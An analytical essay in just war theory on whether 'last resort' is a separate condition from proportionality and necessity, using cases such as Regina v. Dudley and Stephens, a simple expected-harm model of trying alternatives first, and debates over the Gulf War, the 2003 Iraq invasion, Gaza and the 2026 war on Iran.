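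Someone who accepts all this can still agree that violence has no moral weight of its own. The weights depend on who causes a harm and whether they intend it, and both questions arise for peaceful policies too. But these weights count against the rule that Aloyo proposes in place of last resort. He would permit only the policy that is likely to do severe harm to the fewest innocent people, provided that it meets the other just war conditions. This rule treats killing an innocent person as equal to failing to save one. It also ignores harm to people who are liable, even though he endorses the idea of morally weighted harm. He would do better to require the least morally weighted harm, as he did in the working paper's abstract.

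### Removing the condition or renaming it

The argument that last resort is redundant depends on which proportionality condition is used. Aloyo uses Hurka's extended version, which also compares a war with its alternatives, and this comparison replaces the one that last resort required.

Dropping last resort without keeping some comparison between war and its alternatives would permit some wars that do more good than harm even though mediation would save as many people and kill nobody. Aloyo therefore keeps that comparison. He accepts that the remaining question is whether to express it as proportionality or as last resort, so his proposal looks much less drastic than his paper's title suggests.

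In the working paper, a year before the published article, Aloyo called the fourth version "specious last resort" and denied that it was a version of last resort, because it doesn't place war at the end of any series. He also thought Hurka was wrong to treat last resort as a kind of proportionality, because that would make the condition meaningless. In the published article, he accepts the fourth version as the most plausible of the four and sides with Hurka.

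The article's reasons for preferring the word "proportionality" are not very strong. The first is that people understand last resort in contradictory ways, which invites mistakes. But people also disagree about proportionality, and many take it to mean only that a war must do more good than harm. If last resort were dropped from the list of just war conditions, they would think that the comparison with peaceful means had been dropped too. The second reason is that proportionality already takes liability into account. But so does necessity as Lazar defines it, and Aloyo takes the phrase "morally weighted harms" from Lazar's article on necessity. Aloyo is right that "last" poorly describes a condition that a state can meet on the first day of a crisis, but the word "necessity" would solve that problem just as well.

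Redundancy is also a weak objection on its own. A condition that never changes the verdict can't require a deadlier policy, so keeping it only adds some repetition. The repetition may even be useful, because a cabinet working through the list of conditions might compare war only with doing nothing, find that war does more good than harm, and stop there. A separate last resort condition would require it to consider the other alternatives.

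Aloyo answers this in the working paper. He knows of no good evidence that last resort restrains politicians, and he thinks that if it does, the other conditions would probably restrain them in similar ways. He adds that without last resort, politicians might examine sanctions more carefully before imposing them, so fewer innocent people would suffer overall. There is no more evidence for this suggestion than for the claim he is criticising. In any case, governments could judge sanctions by proportionality without changing the conditions for war.

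### The unpredictability of war

Walzer gives a different reason for treating war as the last resort: it regularly brings "unpredictable, unexpected, unintended, and unavoidable horrors". If nobody can foresee what a war will do, it may be a mistake to choose between war and sanctions by comparing estimates of the harm each would cause.

Aloyo replies that we should include the uncertainty in the estimate. A government has to judge a war's chance of success and its proportionality as accurately as it can, including the risk that the war will kill far more innocent people than planned. Suppose, in his own example, that there is a 20% chance the war will spread and kill 200,000 innocent people instead of 25,000. The expected number of innocent deaths rises to 60,000, which is more than the 50,000 under sanctions, so the government should choose the sanctions and needs no separate condition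 to reach that result.

This is a good answer if the government estimates the risk honestly. But a cabinet that wants a war is unlikely to put the risk at 20%, and Lazar thinks we almost always overestimate what force will achieve. If the mistakes mostly favour war, asking for accuracy will not be enough to correct them.

In the working paper, Aloyo suggests applying a more conservative standard to war than to peaceful policies if violent options really are more uncertain. In the published article, he asks only for accuracy. A government that followed the working paper's advice would demand more of a violent policy than of a peaceful one with the same estimated harm. That is close to Lango's presumption against force, and it restores some of the special status that Aloyo wanted to deny violence.

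He also points out that peaceful policies have unexpected effects. The sanctions on Iraq support this point, though not in the way he intended. More than twenty years after the sanctions began, researchers were still revising the death toll, so a government choosing between sanctions and war in 1990 could hardly have predicted it.

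## Whether necessity and proportionality are one test or two

Aloyo and Steinhoff can do without a separate last resort condition because both treat the comparison between war and its alternatives as part of proportionality. Uniacke, replying to Steinhoff, argues that we should keep necessity and proportionality apart. On her account, necessity mainly concerns what will work, while proportionality concerns what is worth more. She says just war theory should not merge considerations that differ morally, because it is supposed to guide action.

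### The club, the screwdriver and the brick

Her main example is the children suffering from the heat in a locked car. Saving them is obviously worth a broken window and damage to somebody else's antique war club, so using the club is proportionate. The passer-by also has to decide whether he needs it. He probably does if the only other tool is the unreliable screwdriver, but not if he also has a house brick that would break the glass just as well.

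The brick doesn't change the club's value or the danger to the children. Using the club is still proportionate, but it is now unnecessary, and Uniacke thinks this alone explains why it would be wrong.

Smashing a car window to retrieve some wilting flowers would be wrong even if the person switched from the club to the brick, because breaking the window at all is too much harm to do for the sake of flowers. He should leave the car alone, whereas the passer-by in the children's case should change tools.

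Harm can also be necessary without being proportionate. Breaking someone's arm might be the only way to stop her stepping into a puddle. A war that kills enormous numbers of people might be a state's only way to end a foreign power's wrongful interference, but the state would still have to ask whether the interference was bad enough to justify those deaths. Uniacke points out that people often blur the distinction in everyday speech by calling force "disproportionate" when they mean that it was more than the situation required.

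The same pair of conditions appears outside war. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think this is permissible, but Uniacke notes that saving the five would not justify it if the bystander could have pulled an emergency brake. The doctrine of double effect, a principle about when we may cause harm that we foresee but do not intend, also requires that we have no harmless way of doing the good and that the good is weighty enough to compensate for the harm.

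### The shipwrecked sailors

Uniacke also uses a famous English criminal case. In July 1884, Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and 17-year-old Richard Parker lost their yacht in a storm 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They took to an open boat with two small tins of turnips. They caught a turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. On the twentieth day Dudley killed Parker, with Stephens's agreement but not Brooks's. The three men lived on Parker's body until a ship rescued them four days later.

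According to Uniacke, the jury accepted that the men would not have survived without the killing, and that Parker, who was unconscious, would have died well before the others. The court still rejected the claim that killing him was the lesser evil. She takes the case to show that an act can be indispensable to survival and still be wrong because of the harm it does.

The legal record supports the main point but not every detail. The jury's findings, which Lord Coleridge read out in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, are more cautious than Uniacke's summary. The jury found that the men would "probably" not have survived without feeding on the boy, Parker, and that he was "likely" to have died before them. It described Parker as helpless and unable to resist, but not as unconscious, and before killing him Dudley told him that his time had come.

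The jury also found that, if someone had to die, there was no greater necessity to kill Parker than to kill one of the men. Uniacke's question, "necessary for what?", helps here because killing somebody may have been necessary to save the rest without it being necessary to kill Parker in particular. It is also unclear why the men could not have waited. The jury found that they had no appreciable chance of living unless they killed someone, but if Parker was likely to die first, they might soon have had a body without killing anyone.

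The judges also did not find that the sailors had chosen the greater evil. On a bare count, killing one person to save three would have been the lesser evil, especially if the one was already dying. Coleridge refused to weigh the lives at all, asking "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" He held that the sailors' situation "was not what the law has ever called necessity", because the private necessity that excuses killing was self-defence against an attacker. He also doubted that the killing was necessary in the ordinary sense, since a ship might have come the next day or never, and in either case killing Parker would have achieved nothing.

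That last argument judges the act by how things might have turned out. If we judge by the evidence the men had, as Lazar does, their claim of necessity is stronger, since no sail was in sight and they had no reasonable prospect of rescue. But the court ruled that such a killing is murder even if the killer reasonably believes it to be his only chance of survival, according to the summary in Open Casebook's *Punishment & Abolition*. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

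So Uniacke is right that necessity was not enough to justify the killing. But the killing may still have been proportionate in the sense of having a favourable balance of harms. The judges may simply have thought that nobody may kill an innocent person to save himself, whatever the balance. We can still express this as a judgement of proportionality if we give enough extra weight to killing the innocent. McMahan does something similar when he says that harming people who are not liable is proportionate only if it prevents *substantially* greater harm to others. He calls this wide proportionality, as opposed to narrow proportionality, which limits the harm we may do to people who are liable.

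Coleridge quotes an example from Sir Matthew Hale, an earlier English judge. An attacker will kill a man unless the man kills an innocent person nearby. Hale says the man "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent", though he may kill the attacker if he cannot otherwise save his life. If he can't overpower the attacker, killing the innocent person is necessary for his survival. But it is not the lesser evil, since an innocent person dies either way. Uniacke's distinction fits this case better than it fits the sailors' case.

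It is unclear how much any of this tells us about war. The fuller law report, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, records that the judges set aside "all the incidents of war" because they were dealing with a private killing.

### When the options differ in reliability

Even in Uniacke's case, the passer-by has to make a small judgement of value. He should use the brick because it works as well as the club and is worth much less, which makes the choice look easy. He would have to reconsider if the brick were somebody's only souvenir of a demolished family home.

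The best reply in defense of merging the two tests concerns options that differ in both reliability and harm. In an example from *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, soldiers can choose an option that is certain to save 100 civilians but will kill one innocent bystander as a side effect, or one that has an 80% chance of saving the civilians and kills no bystanders. McMahan thinks the bystander's death is not unnecessary, because the first option is so much more reliable and can be expected to save 20 more people.

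Now suppose that the gentler option has a 97% chance of success. The certain option would be expected to save only three more people, and it kills one bystander. If killing a bystander is no worse than failing to save someone, the killing still counts as necessary. If killing one bystander is justified only when it saves at least five people, a ratio that McMahan assumes for a different example in the same chapter, the killing is unnecessary. Two officers could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether they need to kill the bystander, because they disagree about how much a life they take should count against the lives they save. Judging proportionality requires settling the same question.

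Uniacke concedes much of this. She says that necessity involves "principally (although not exclusively)" empirical judgements, and she accepts that calling an alternative too risky or too unreliable is an evaluation. She also accepts Steinhoff's point that her examples rest on a prior value judgement that breaking the window with either tool would be proportionate. But she denies that this makes necessity mainly a judgement about comparative moral value. When a cook chooses an electric mixer over a hand whisk because it whips cream faster, she says, the choice has nothing to do with proportionality.

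That is true of the mixer, but only because the cook's choice of tool harms nobody. If the mixer would wake a sleeping baby, the cook would have to decide whether whipping the cream faster was worth it.

Uniacke's word "principally" suits the locked car because nobody doubts that the children matter more than the club, only whether the screwdriver would work. In McMahan's example we know the chances, so the doubt is about how to weigh the deaths. A government considering war usually faces both kinds of doubt. It doesn't know whether mediation would succeed, and its members may disagree about how many people the country may kill to improve the odds. So necessity is sometimes mainly a matter of prediction, but that depends on the case and is not part of what necessity means.

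### The pressure pad

Lazar agrees that necessity requires weighing values, but he keeps proportionality as a separate condition. He explains why with a case in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. A man can save his wrist from an attacker only by leaving his foot on a pressure pad, which kills the attacker, or by lifting it, which puts the attacker in hospital for a year.

For illustration, suppose a broken wrist counts as 5 units of harm, a year in hospital as 30 and death as 100. Leaving the foot where it is kills the attacker, which inflicts 100 units to avert 5. Lifting it inflicts 30 to avert the same 5. To judge necessity, Lazar compares only these two options. Killing the attacker is unnecessary because it inflicts 70 more units and averts no more harm. Lifting the foot passes the necessity test because it is the less harmful of the two.

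To judge proportionality, Lazar compares each option with doing no harm, even though the man cannot choose that. If he did no harm, he would suffer a broken wrist and the attacker would stay out of hospital. Inflicting 30 units of harm to avert 5 is far too much, so both options are disproportionate.

Proportionality can compare an act with something nobody can do, because the harm that a threat can justify should not grow when the defender runs out of good choices. If proportionality considered only available options, a year in hospital would become a proportionate response to a threatened wrist merely because the other dart was lethal. Necessity has a different purpose, which is to rule out harm that the defender could have avoided without an unacceptable burden, so only the options he has are relevant to it.

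The two conditions give the same result again if we add Lazar's third dart, which only gives the attacker a headache. Suppose the headache counts as 1 unit of harm and the dart has an 80% chance of saving the wrist, so it averts an expected 4 units. Putting the attacker in hospital would inflict 29 more units than the dart and avert only 1 more, so it now fails both conditions.

Lazar considers dropping proportionality, which would make lifting the foot in the original case justified self-defence and not just the lesser evil. He rejects this because putting someone in hospital for a year to save a wrist is still wrongful in one respect, even when the only alternative is worse.

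Having both conditions also allows Lazar to say how badly someone has acted. Suppose a woman kills a would-be murderer whom she could easily have disarmed. The killing is unnecessary, but it is better than letting him kill her, and it would have been justified if she could not have disarmed him. Now suppose she kills a man to stop him from pinching her, when a push would have been enough. This killing is both unnecessary and disproportionate, and she would have done better to put up with the pinch. If we said only that each woman failed to choose the best option, we would miss how much worse the second killing is.

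### What the merger claims

Steinhoff says that necessity is part of proportionality, and Uniacke says that it isn't. They could be disagreeing about any of three questions, which have different answers: whether we can define one condition in terms of the other, whether an act can meet one condition and fail the other, and whether someone making a decision does better to consider them separately.

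As a matter of definition, the view that necessity and proportionality are one test has the stronger case. Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, calls the necessity conditions "comparative versions" of the proportionality conditions. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan gives a method for turning a question about necessity into one about proportionality, concerning only the harm that the gentler option would leave. Suppose that a victim can stop a would-be murderer either by killing him or by disabling him harmlessly, in which case he will still give her a painful bruise. We treat the bruise as the default outcome and ask whether killing him would be a proportionate way to avoid it. It would not, so killing him is unnecessary.

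The method also applies to longer lists of options. If a defender has four options and one of them is to do no harm, there are six pairs to compare. Three pairs compare a harmful option with doing no harm, and on Lazar's account proportionality requires these comparisons. The other three compare one harmful option with another. In all six we ask whether the extra harm averted justifies the extra harm inflicted. Uniacke imagines Steinhoff replying that the club is disproportionate when a brick is available, and she objects that this would shift the points of comparison. But someone who defines necessity as a comparison between options has already specified what is compared with what, so the reply doesn't shift the points of comparison.

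McMahan raises what he calls a "powerful objection" to his own method. Comparing options in pairs may not produce a consistent ranking, because a factor that matters between A and C may be absent when we compare either of them with B. A could be better than B, and B better than C, while C is better than A. The result would then depend on the order in which we compare them. If C does the least harm, McMahan's method starts with C. If we compare C with B first, B replaces C, and A then replaces B. If we compare C with A first, we keep C, and B then replaces it. McMahan suspects that every method of choosing the morally best option faces this problem. If he is right, the problem gives us no reason to think that necessity needs its own definition.

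Uniacke is right that the two conditions can give different verdicts. Using the club when there is a brick to hand is proportionate but unnecessary, and breaking an arm to keep someone out of a puddle may be necessary but is disproportionate. Since an act can meet either condition without meeting the other, they are different conditions, even if we can define one in terms of the other. Similarly, we can define "grandmother" using only the ideas of being a parent and being female, but not every parent is a grandmother.

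McMahan's case of the ten attackers illustrates the same point. The rescuer can kill all ten, or kill one attacker along with two bystanders, and both options are proportionate when compared with doing nothing. If we made only that comparison, we would have no ground for choosing between them.

A supporter of the merger could reply that nobody wants to make only that comparison. A single test that covered every option, including doing nothing, would forbid almost the same acts as the two conditions do together. This seems right for decisions to go to war, since a state can usually stay at peace, and Lazar has proved that when it can, a harm that passes his necessity test is also proportionate. Even in the pressure pad case, the man must lift his foot under both approaches. They differ only on whether he has wronged his attacker, which might affect whether he owes the attacker an apology or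 help with the hospital bills.

The case for asking about necessity and proportionality separately when making decisions is better, though less conclusive. The strongest reason, given in McMahan's *Proportionate Defense*, is that a government should respond differently to the two kinds of failure. If a war would be proportionate but unnecessary, there must be another way of dealing with the threat, and the government should take it. If a war would be necessary but disproportionate, the government has no permissible way of resisting and must put up with the wrong. Ministers who learn only that a war is "disproportionate", in the merged sense, don't know whether to look for another way of dealing with the threat or put up with the wrong.

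Comparing every option would show officials whether there is another way, but no cabinet starts with a full list of options. Asking specifically about alternatives gives them a reason to look for some. Uniacke similarly says that a necessity condition requires us to give due consideration to other means.

Uniacke's distinction between prediction and value also suggests how to divide the work. Intelligence officers and diplomats are better placed than ministers to estimate whether sanctions would succeed, while ministers have to answer for the deaths. But this division works only if the officials report a probability. If they give sanctions a 60% chance of success, ministers can decide whether a war with a better chance is worth the additional killing. Officials who instead report that sanctions are "not reliable enough" have already made that decision, perhaps without noticing. Officials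 and ministers are therefore less likely to confuse Uniacke's two questions if they remember her opponents' point about reliability.

Asking about necessity and proportionality separately also has a risk, because people tend to assume that an act is justified once it is shown to be necessary. Coleridge feared that if the law accepted the sailors' defence, whoever stood to gain from a killing would decide whether it was necessary, and he quoted Milton, who called necessity "the tyrant's plea". A government may be able to show that only war will recover a strip of desert, but it still has to show that the desert is worth the lives the war would take.

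## Whether alternatives must be tried or only compared

When officials tell a cabinet that sanctions have a 60% chance of success, they are usually forecasting the result of sanctions that nobody has tried. Under the comparative reading, the cabinet may reject sanctions on such a forecast if it has good evidence that war would be better, whereas the exhaustion reading requires it to try any promising alternative first.

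The Catholic Catechism has wording that fits each reading. One paragraph allows self-defence "once all peace efforts have failed", which implies that they were tried. The next requires only that other means "have been shown to be impractical or ineffective", and a government might show that without trying them. International law has a similar ambiguity. According to Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*, a state may use force in self-defence only if peaceful means are exhausted or incapable of dealing with the attack.

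### Reasons to try first

Trying an alternative produces information that a forecast cannot. Governments in a dispute have reasons to hide what they would settle for, so outsiders can only guess. The response to an offer, whether an acceptance, a counter-offer or a refusal, is better evidence than that guess.

Trying alternatives first also helps correct the overconfidence in force that Lazar describes. Governments can underestimate a war's damage too. *The Just-War Theory After the Gulf War*, a review of the Catholic debate about that war, reports that the harm to Iraq's infrastructure exceeded what military planners had expected and even what people worried about civilians had feared. Pope Leo XIV made a related point about the war on Iran that began in February 2026, warning that a "delusion of omnipotence" makes force seem preferable to diplomacy (Morkevicius 2026, *'Just war' has guided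 Catholic thinking on conflict for centuries*).

War is also irreversible, whereas a state that first tries a hopeless measure can usually still fight afterwards. A public rule that requires a trial is harder to abuse than one that requires only a comparison. Anyone can see whether a state has imposed sanctions and for how long, but hardly anyone outside the government can check a secret estimate that sanctions had only a 10% chance of success.

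### Reasons not to wait

The main objection to requiring that alternatives be tried is that people suffer in the meantime. Francis Winters, a theologian who wrote about the Gulf War in 1991, objected to making a conquered country negotiate for an unspecified time while the aggressor "pillages" it. The alternative may also do harm itself, as sanctions do.

Trying alternatives to war can also give an adversary time to arm. In *Peace in Gaza?*, Cassam (2026) lists five things normally needed for a peace agreement, including each side's trust that the other won't use the talks to prepare for more fighting. He quotes the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman, who thinks that talks with terrorists who reject the other side's right to exist will probably do little except give them "breathing space". If Byman is right about a particular group, talking to it first could lead to a worse war later.

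### A model of trying first

How much these reasons matter depends on the size of the harms and the chance that the trial succeeds. Let *W* be the morally weighted harm of going to war now, and let *A* be the harm of a trial, including any harm the aggressor does while it lasts. The trial succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the state goes to war, and the delay has made that war worse by *D*. Assume for simplicity that war is equally sure to succeed now or later, and that a successful trial achieves the just cause as fully as war would.

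Fighting now costs *W*. Trying first has an expected cost of

*A* + (1 − *p*)(*W* + *D*).

So trying first does less expected harm when

*pW* > *A* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

The left side is the harm of war that the trial can be expected to avoid, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting. Rearranging gives the chance of success that the trial needs:

*p* > (*A* + *D*) / (*W* + *D*).

If *W* is 100, *A* is 10 and *D* is 20, *p* must exceed 30/120, or 0.25. The other rows of this table change one or two of these figures.

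| Situation | *W* | *A* | *D* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| A massacre continues during the trial | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.83 |
| The adversary arms quickly | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.55 |
| War is twice as harmful as expected | 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Waiting costs almost nothing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The comparative reading is more permissive in the massacre row. Talks with a 50% chance of success surely have a reasonable chance, so a rule requiring states to try every promising measure would require talks, unless the rule's time limit had already run out. The comparison favours fighting at once. If *A* is at least as large as *W*, no chance of success is high enough to justify trying talks first.

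In the last row, the comparative reading would require a government to try a measure with only a 2% chance of success, because the attempt would do so little harm and might avoid a war. Few people would call that a reasonable chance, so the comparative reading can require a larger number of peaceful measures than the version that requires only promising ones.

The assumption that war is equally sure to succeed later is often false, but we can allow for this by increasing *D*. Suppose delay would reduce the chance of victory from 100% to 90%, and defeat would add 300 units of harm. That adds 30 to *D*, so in the original example *D* becomes 50 and the trial needs a 40% chance of success.

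### Trying first as an option to compare

On the comparative reading, a state has to consider three options, which are fighting now, talking without fighting later, and talking first and then fighting if the talks fail. Debates about war often leave out the third by treating a decision to talk as a decision not to fight. In the original example, talks have a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that leaving the wrong unremedied would do 300 units of harm.

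| Option | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 100 |
| Talk, and accept the wrong if the talks fail | 10 + 0.7 × 300 = 220 |
| Talk, and fight if the talks fail | 10 + 0.7 × 120 = 94 |

The third row shows that war is not yet necessary. Talking first is just as sure to achieve the just cause and does less expected harm, so even the comparative reading requires trying talks here. A cabinet that looked only at the first two rows would wrongly conclude that war was necessary.

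Last resort doesn't require endless trials, because each failure is evidence about whether the next attempt will work. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent is open to a settlement, and a 60% chance that one round of talks would find the terms if so. The first round then has a 30% chance of success, which is above the 25% it needs. If it fails, the chance that the opponent is open to a settlement falls to about 29%, and a second round would have about a 17% chance of success. War would now cost 120, so with the same costs of delay a second round needs a chance of about 21%. The government may therefore stop talking, even though, as Walzer said, it could always try again.

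A government may sometimes reject an untried alternative on a forecast alone, but the forecast must be much more reliable when waiting would do little harm. If an alternative is worth trying even at a 1% chance of success, the government would need very strong evidence to rule it out. If thousands of people would die during the trial, a reasonable forecast of failure should be enough, because otherwise they would die so that the government could test its forecast.

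The weakness of this answer is that the government supplies the estimate. In the original example, a cabinet that wants a war can justify it just by lowering *p* from 0.3 to 0.2. That is a good reason for the law, or a parliament, to require the government to try alternatives first unless waiting would obviously do serious harm, even if the moral test is comparative.

### Sanctions against Iraq in 1990 and 1991

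Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United Nations soon imposed comprehensive sanctions. That autumn, retired military leaders and defence officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that sanctions could force Iraq to withdraw. On 15 November Archbishop Daniel Pilarczyk, the president of the US Catholic Conference, wrote to President Bush to support continuing the sanctions. The Conference's leaders thought there was "a moral imperative" to pursue sanctions until their possibilities were exhausted. The coalition attacked in January 1991, after about five months of sanctions.

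*The Gulf War and the Criterion of Last Resort* (1992) argues that the sanctions never had a full chance to work, because on 8 November the United States decided to double its forces in the Gulf to prepare for a military solution. Like many other critics, the paper holds that this seriously compromised the claim that the war was just. The theologian Oliver O'Donovan had replied to such critics that comprehensive sanctions are themselves a form of indiscriminate warfare, aimed at the weakest people in a country. The paper accepts that this reply has force but answers that the UN Charter puts sanctions before military action. That is only partly right, since the Charter also lets the Security Council skip sanctions it expects to fail.

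Winters disputed the critics' premise that the coalition had to satisfy last resort. He thought the condition bound whoever started the war, which was Iraq. Once Iraq had invaded, Kuwait and any allies it could quickly gather had an immediate right to resist. *The Just-War Theory After the Gulf War* accepts this for Kuwait but not for the United States, which had to decide separately whether to join the war. By then the fighting had paused, and it mattered a great deal whether something less bloody would free Kuwait. This seems right, because Kuwait's right to defend itself doesn't show that a huge counter-attack months later was necessary.

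The article also points out that doing nothing would not have left Kuwait at peace. Iraqi forces treated many Kuwaiti civilians cruelly and executed some of them, and these harms count towards *A*.

But the harm from waiting grew between August and January. The coalition needed months to move its troops, so at first the sanctions did not delay the war. They were worth trying if they had some chance of success and did little harm themselves. Once the troops were ready, every further month of sanctions meant another month of occupation. Whether the war was a last resort by then depends on how likely sanctions were to work with another six months or a year. The former officials thought they could work in that time, but Winters thought the historical record gave reason for doubt. The exhaustion reading is no clearer here, because nobody had agreed in advance how long to give the sanctions.

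### The containment of Iraq until 2003

After the Gulf War, the United States and its allies tried to contain Saddam Hussein's government. In *Arguing About War*, a talk about his book of that name, Walzer (2006) says the policy combined an embargo, UN weapons inspections, and no-fly zones in the north and south that stopped Iraq from using its aircraft against its own people. Walzer judges that the policy kept Saddam from building banned weapons and massacring Iraqis, and that the 2003 war was therefore unnecessary.

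On that evidence, the invasion fails the last-resort requirement on both readings. The alternative had not failed, so the state had not exhausted it, and it was achieving the main aim with much less harm than a war. Many governments believed in 2003 that Iraq had banned weapons, but letting the inspections continue would have tested that belief before any fighting, which answers the objection that Walzer is judging with hindsight.

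Containment doesn't fit the model perfectly, because it never reaches a point of success at which a state can end it. It also did not remove Saddam. Walzer admits that it is hard to say why an open-ended policy is better than a short war that produces a new government, though he thinks patience would have been better in 2003. Containment had the advantage of leaving open, each year, the choice of whether to go to war, and the war was not short.

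Walzer's less familiar point is that the states opposing the invasion said containment was working but weren't helping to enforce it. By the end, the Americans were doing almost all the work, and a state left to enforce a policy alone may not do so indefinitely. Walzer thinks the United States would have found it much harder to abandon containment if more countries had enforced the embargo, insisted on inspections and flown the patrols.

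A government comparing war with a collective policy has to base the comparison on the participation other states will probably give, not the participation they ought to give, because an embargo that nobody enforces will not protect anyone. But it should first ask the others to do more, and it can't count its own withdrawal as a failure of the policy. The United States could have kept containing Iraq, so the lack of help was a reason to ask other states to share the burden and did not prove that war was the only option left.

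Walzer also notes that containment used force. Stopping ships at sea and bombing air defences are acts of war under international law, though very different from a full invasion. A rule that a state must exhaust every measure short of force before using any force would leave out this middle range. Walzer thinks limited force should come before war and needs its own, more permissive theory.

### The dispute over Gaza

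Israel had not tried most of the alternatives raised in the Gaza debate. In *Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, McMahan (2024) lists nine measures Israel could have taken after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 instead of invading. Five were defensive: a stronger barrier, many more combat-ready troops along the border, better missile defence, repaired intelligence systems, and cooperation with Egypt against smuggling. The others included international peacekeepers, an end to the blockade, and work towards a Palestinian state. He argues that the defensive measures alone would have prevented Hamas from killing anywhere near as many people again, but he concedes that he can't prove such claims.

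In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, Lucas (2025) objects to that concession, calling McMahan's proposals largely speculative judgements made with hindsight. He thinks they were "at least somewhat unlikely to succeed" and that Israel's enemies could have taken them as signs of weakness. McMahan also argued that the invasion would lead to more Israeli deaths than defence would and create new recruits for Hamas. Lucas replies that nearly every war causes deaths and resentment, so a necessity condition that relied on these facts would rule out almost all wars.

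McMahan rightly answers in *Israel's War Against Gazans* that nobody can judge necessity without asking what would have happened otherwise. Lucas does this himself when he predicts that restraint would have invited more attacks. Yet Lucas also calls it futile to speculate about which outcome was more likely. If it is futile, Israel could not have shown that the invasion was necessary either, and the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. Most accounts of last resort place that burden on the side that wants to fight.

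Lucas's other objection fails under a proper comparison of war with its alternatives. The deaths and resentment a war causes count against its necessity only if some alternative would have protected people with less harm, and in many wars there isn't one.

The model also shows why Israel could have reinforced the border at once and invaded later if that failed, instead of choosing between invading and relying on defence forever. On the figure McMahan uses, the war had killed 68,229 people by October 2025, so even a modest chance of avoiding that harm would have justified some delay. Waiting would also have done harm, since Hamas was holding most of the 251 hostages it had taken. McMahan believes early negotiations would have freed more of them, and sooner, but that is another forecast.

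Cassam argues that Israel had tried the main alternatives, because containment and defence had "been tried and failed catastrophically on 7 October". In *Peace in Gaza*, McMahan (2026) replies that the government had left the border largely unprotected and sent the troops to the West Bank instead. He thinks that combat-ready forces stationed at close intervals along the 37-mile border could have prevented almost all the killing. Cassam anticipates this reply and says that there is a limit to how well Israel can protect its borders against a determined enemy. That is true, but the border was thinly guarded on 7 October, so the attack did not show where that limit lies.

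McMahan and Lucas also disagree about states whose own conduct leaves them without alternatives to war. McMahan's 2024 article borrows a case from Daniel Schwartz in which someone could safely run away from a murderer but deliberately cuts off her retreat, so that she has to kill him or die. McMahan thinks this reduces the harm she may do. Lucas points out that a homeowner who forgets to lock the door may still resist a burglar, and that Schwartz himself allows that the killing may be justified as the lesser evil. But the homeowner is only careless, whereas the person in Schwartz's case acts deliberately. A government that deliberately wrecks negotiations may still have to defend its citizens, but it can't cite the failed negotiations as evidence that peaceful means don't work.

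### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. Oman had mediated three rounds of indirect talks, and Politis' *The Iran War* reports that the mediators described "significant progress". *Neither preemptive nor legal* (Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, 2026) reports that the third round ended two days before the attack, with both sides agreeing to continue. Hours before the strikes, Oman's foreign minister said on American television that a deal was within reach, according to an article in Fair Observer. The campaign formally ended on 17 June with a memorandum between the United States and Iran, according to the Israeli institute ICGS.

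Some critics applied the exhaustion reading directly. *The War on Iran Fails Every Test of Justice*, a post on an anti-war blog, insists that a state must exhaust the alternatives and not merely consider them. Just Security's primer also concludes that the war was not a last resort, but it uses a less demanding test. It accepts that a state need not continue futile talks indefinitely, but finds no reason to think that time had run out for more diplomacy, sanctions or Security Council action. After the strikes of June 2025, President Trump had said that Iran's main enrichment facilities were "obliterated", and Israel's chief of staff had said that the programme had been set back by years. If they were right, a few more weeks of talks would probably have added little risk.

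Defenders of the war relied on Iran's record. In Catholic World Report's *Is the war in Iran just?*, the philosopher J. Budziszewski argues that a state may fight once it is "plain to a reasonable person that talking has failed". He thinks this was plain because Iran had broken all its agreements and used negotiations to gain time to enrich uranium. Regent University's *US-Israel war with Iran* adds that in the last week of talks Iran rejected a final chance to give up enrichment and, according to an American envoy, boasted of having enough enriched uranium for eleven bombs. It also argues that waiting would have led to more American deaths and probably made the strikes less accurate, which corresponds to a large *D* in the model.

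A history of bad faith lowers the chance that talks will succeed, but the agreement to continue and the mediators' reports are evidence that they could. That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because mediators have reasons to sound hopeful, and an article in Dawn describes the Omani minister's appearance as a last effort to avert the war.

It also matters what the talks were supposed to achieve. According to IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense*, Washington had come to demand that Iran stop all enrichment, dismantle missiles and change its conduct in the region. Iran rejected the demand for zero enrichment as incompatible with its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the just cause was to prevent an Iranian bomb, this refusal does not prove that talks could not have achieved it, because a deal with strict limits and inspections might have been enough. This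 is again Uniacke's question of what the war was necessary for.

On the public evidence, the war was probably not a last resort on either reading. The talks had not clearly failed, and continuing them for a few weeks seems likely to have done little harm compared with the war. Secret evidence that Iran was about to build a weapon could change this conclusion. But First Things' *Just War Theory and Epic Fury* goes too far in suggesting that leaders deserve the benefit of the doubt on such matters. The article leaves open whether realistic alternatives existed, and it starts from a strong presumption against violence. That presumption would barely constrain leaders if they received the benefit of the doubt about whether they had overcome it.

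### What makes a trial genuine

In each of these disputes, one side could say that peaceful means had already been tried. How strongly a failed trial counts against a policy depends on how likely the trial was to succeed if the policy was sound. In the earlier example, a government began with a 50% belief that its opponent would settle, and a failed round of serious talks reduced this to 29%. Suppose instead that the envoys had no authority to offer anything, so the round had a 5% chance of success even with a willing opponent. After the round failed, the government should lower its belief only to about 49%.

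A genuine trial of an alternative to war is one that would probably succeed if the alternative could work. How long it must last depends on how the measure works. Sanctions work by using up an opponent's reserves and patience, so their deadline should be based on an estimate of how long that takes, not on when the troops will be ready. If too many people would die during that wait, the government should say so and defend its decision as based on a forecast, rather than claim that sanctions failed.

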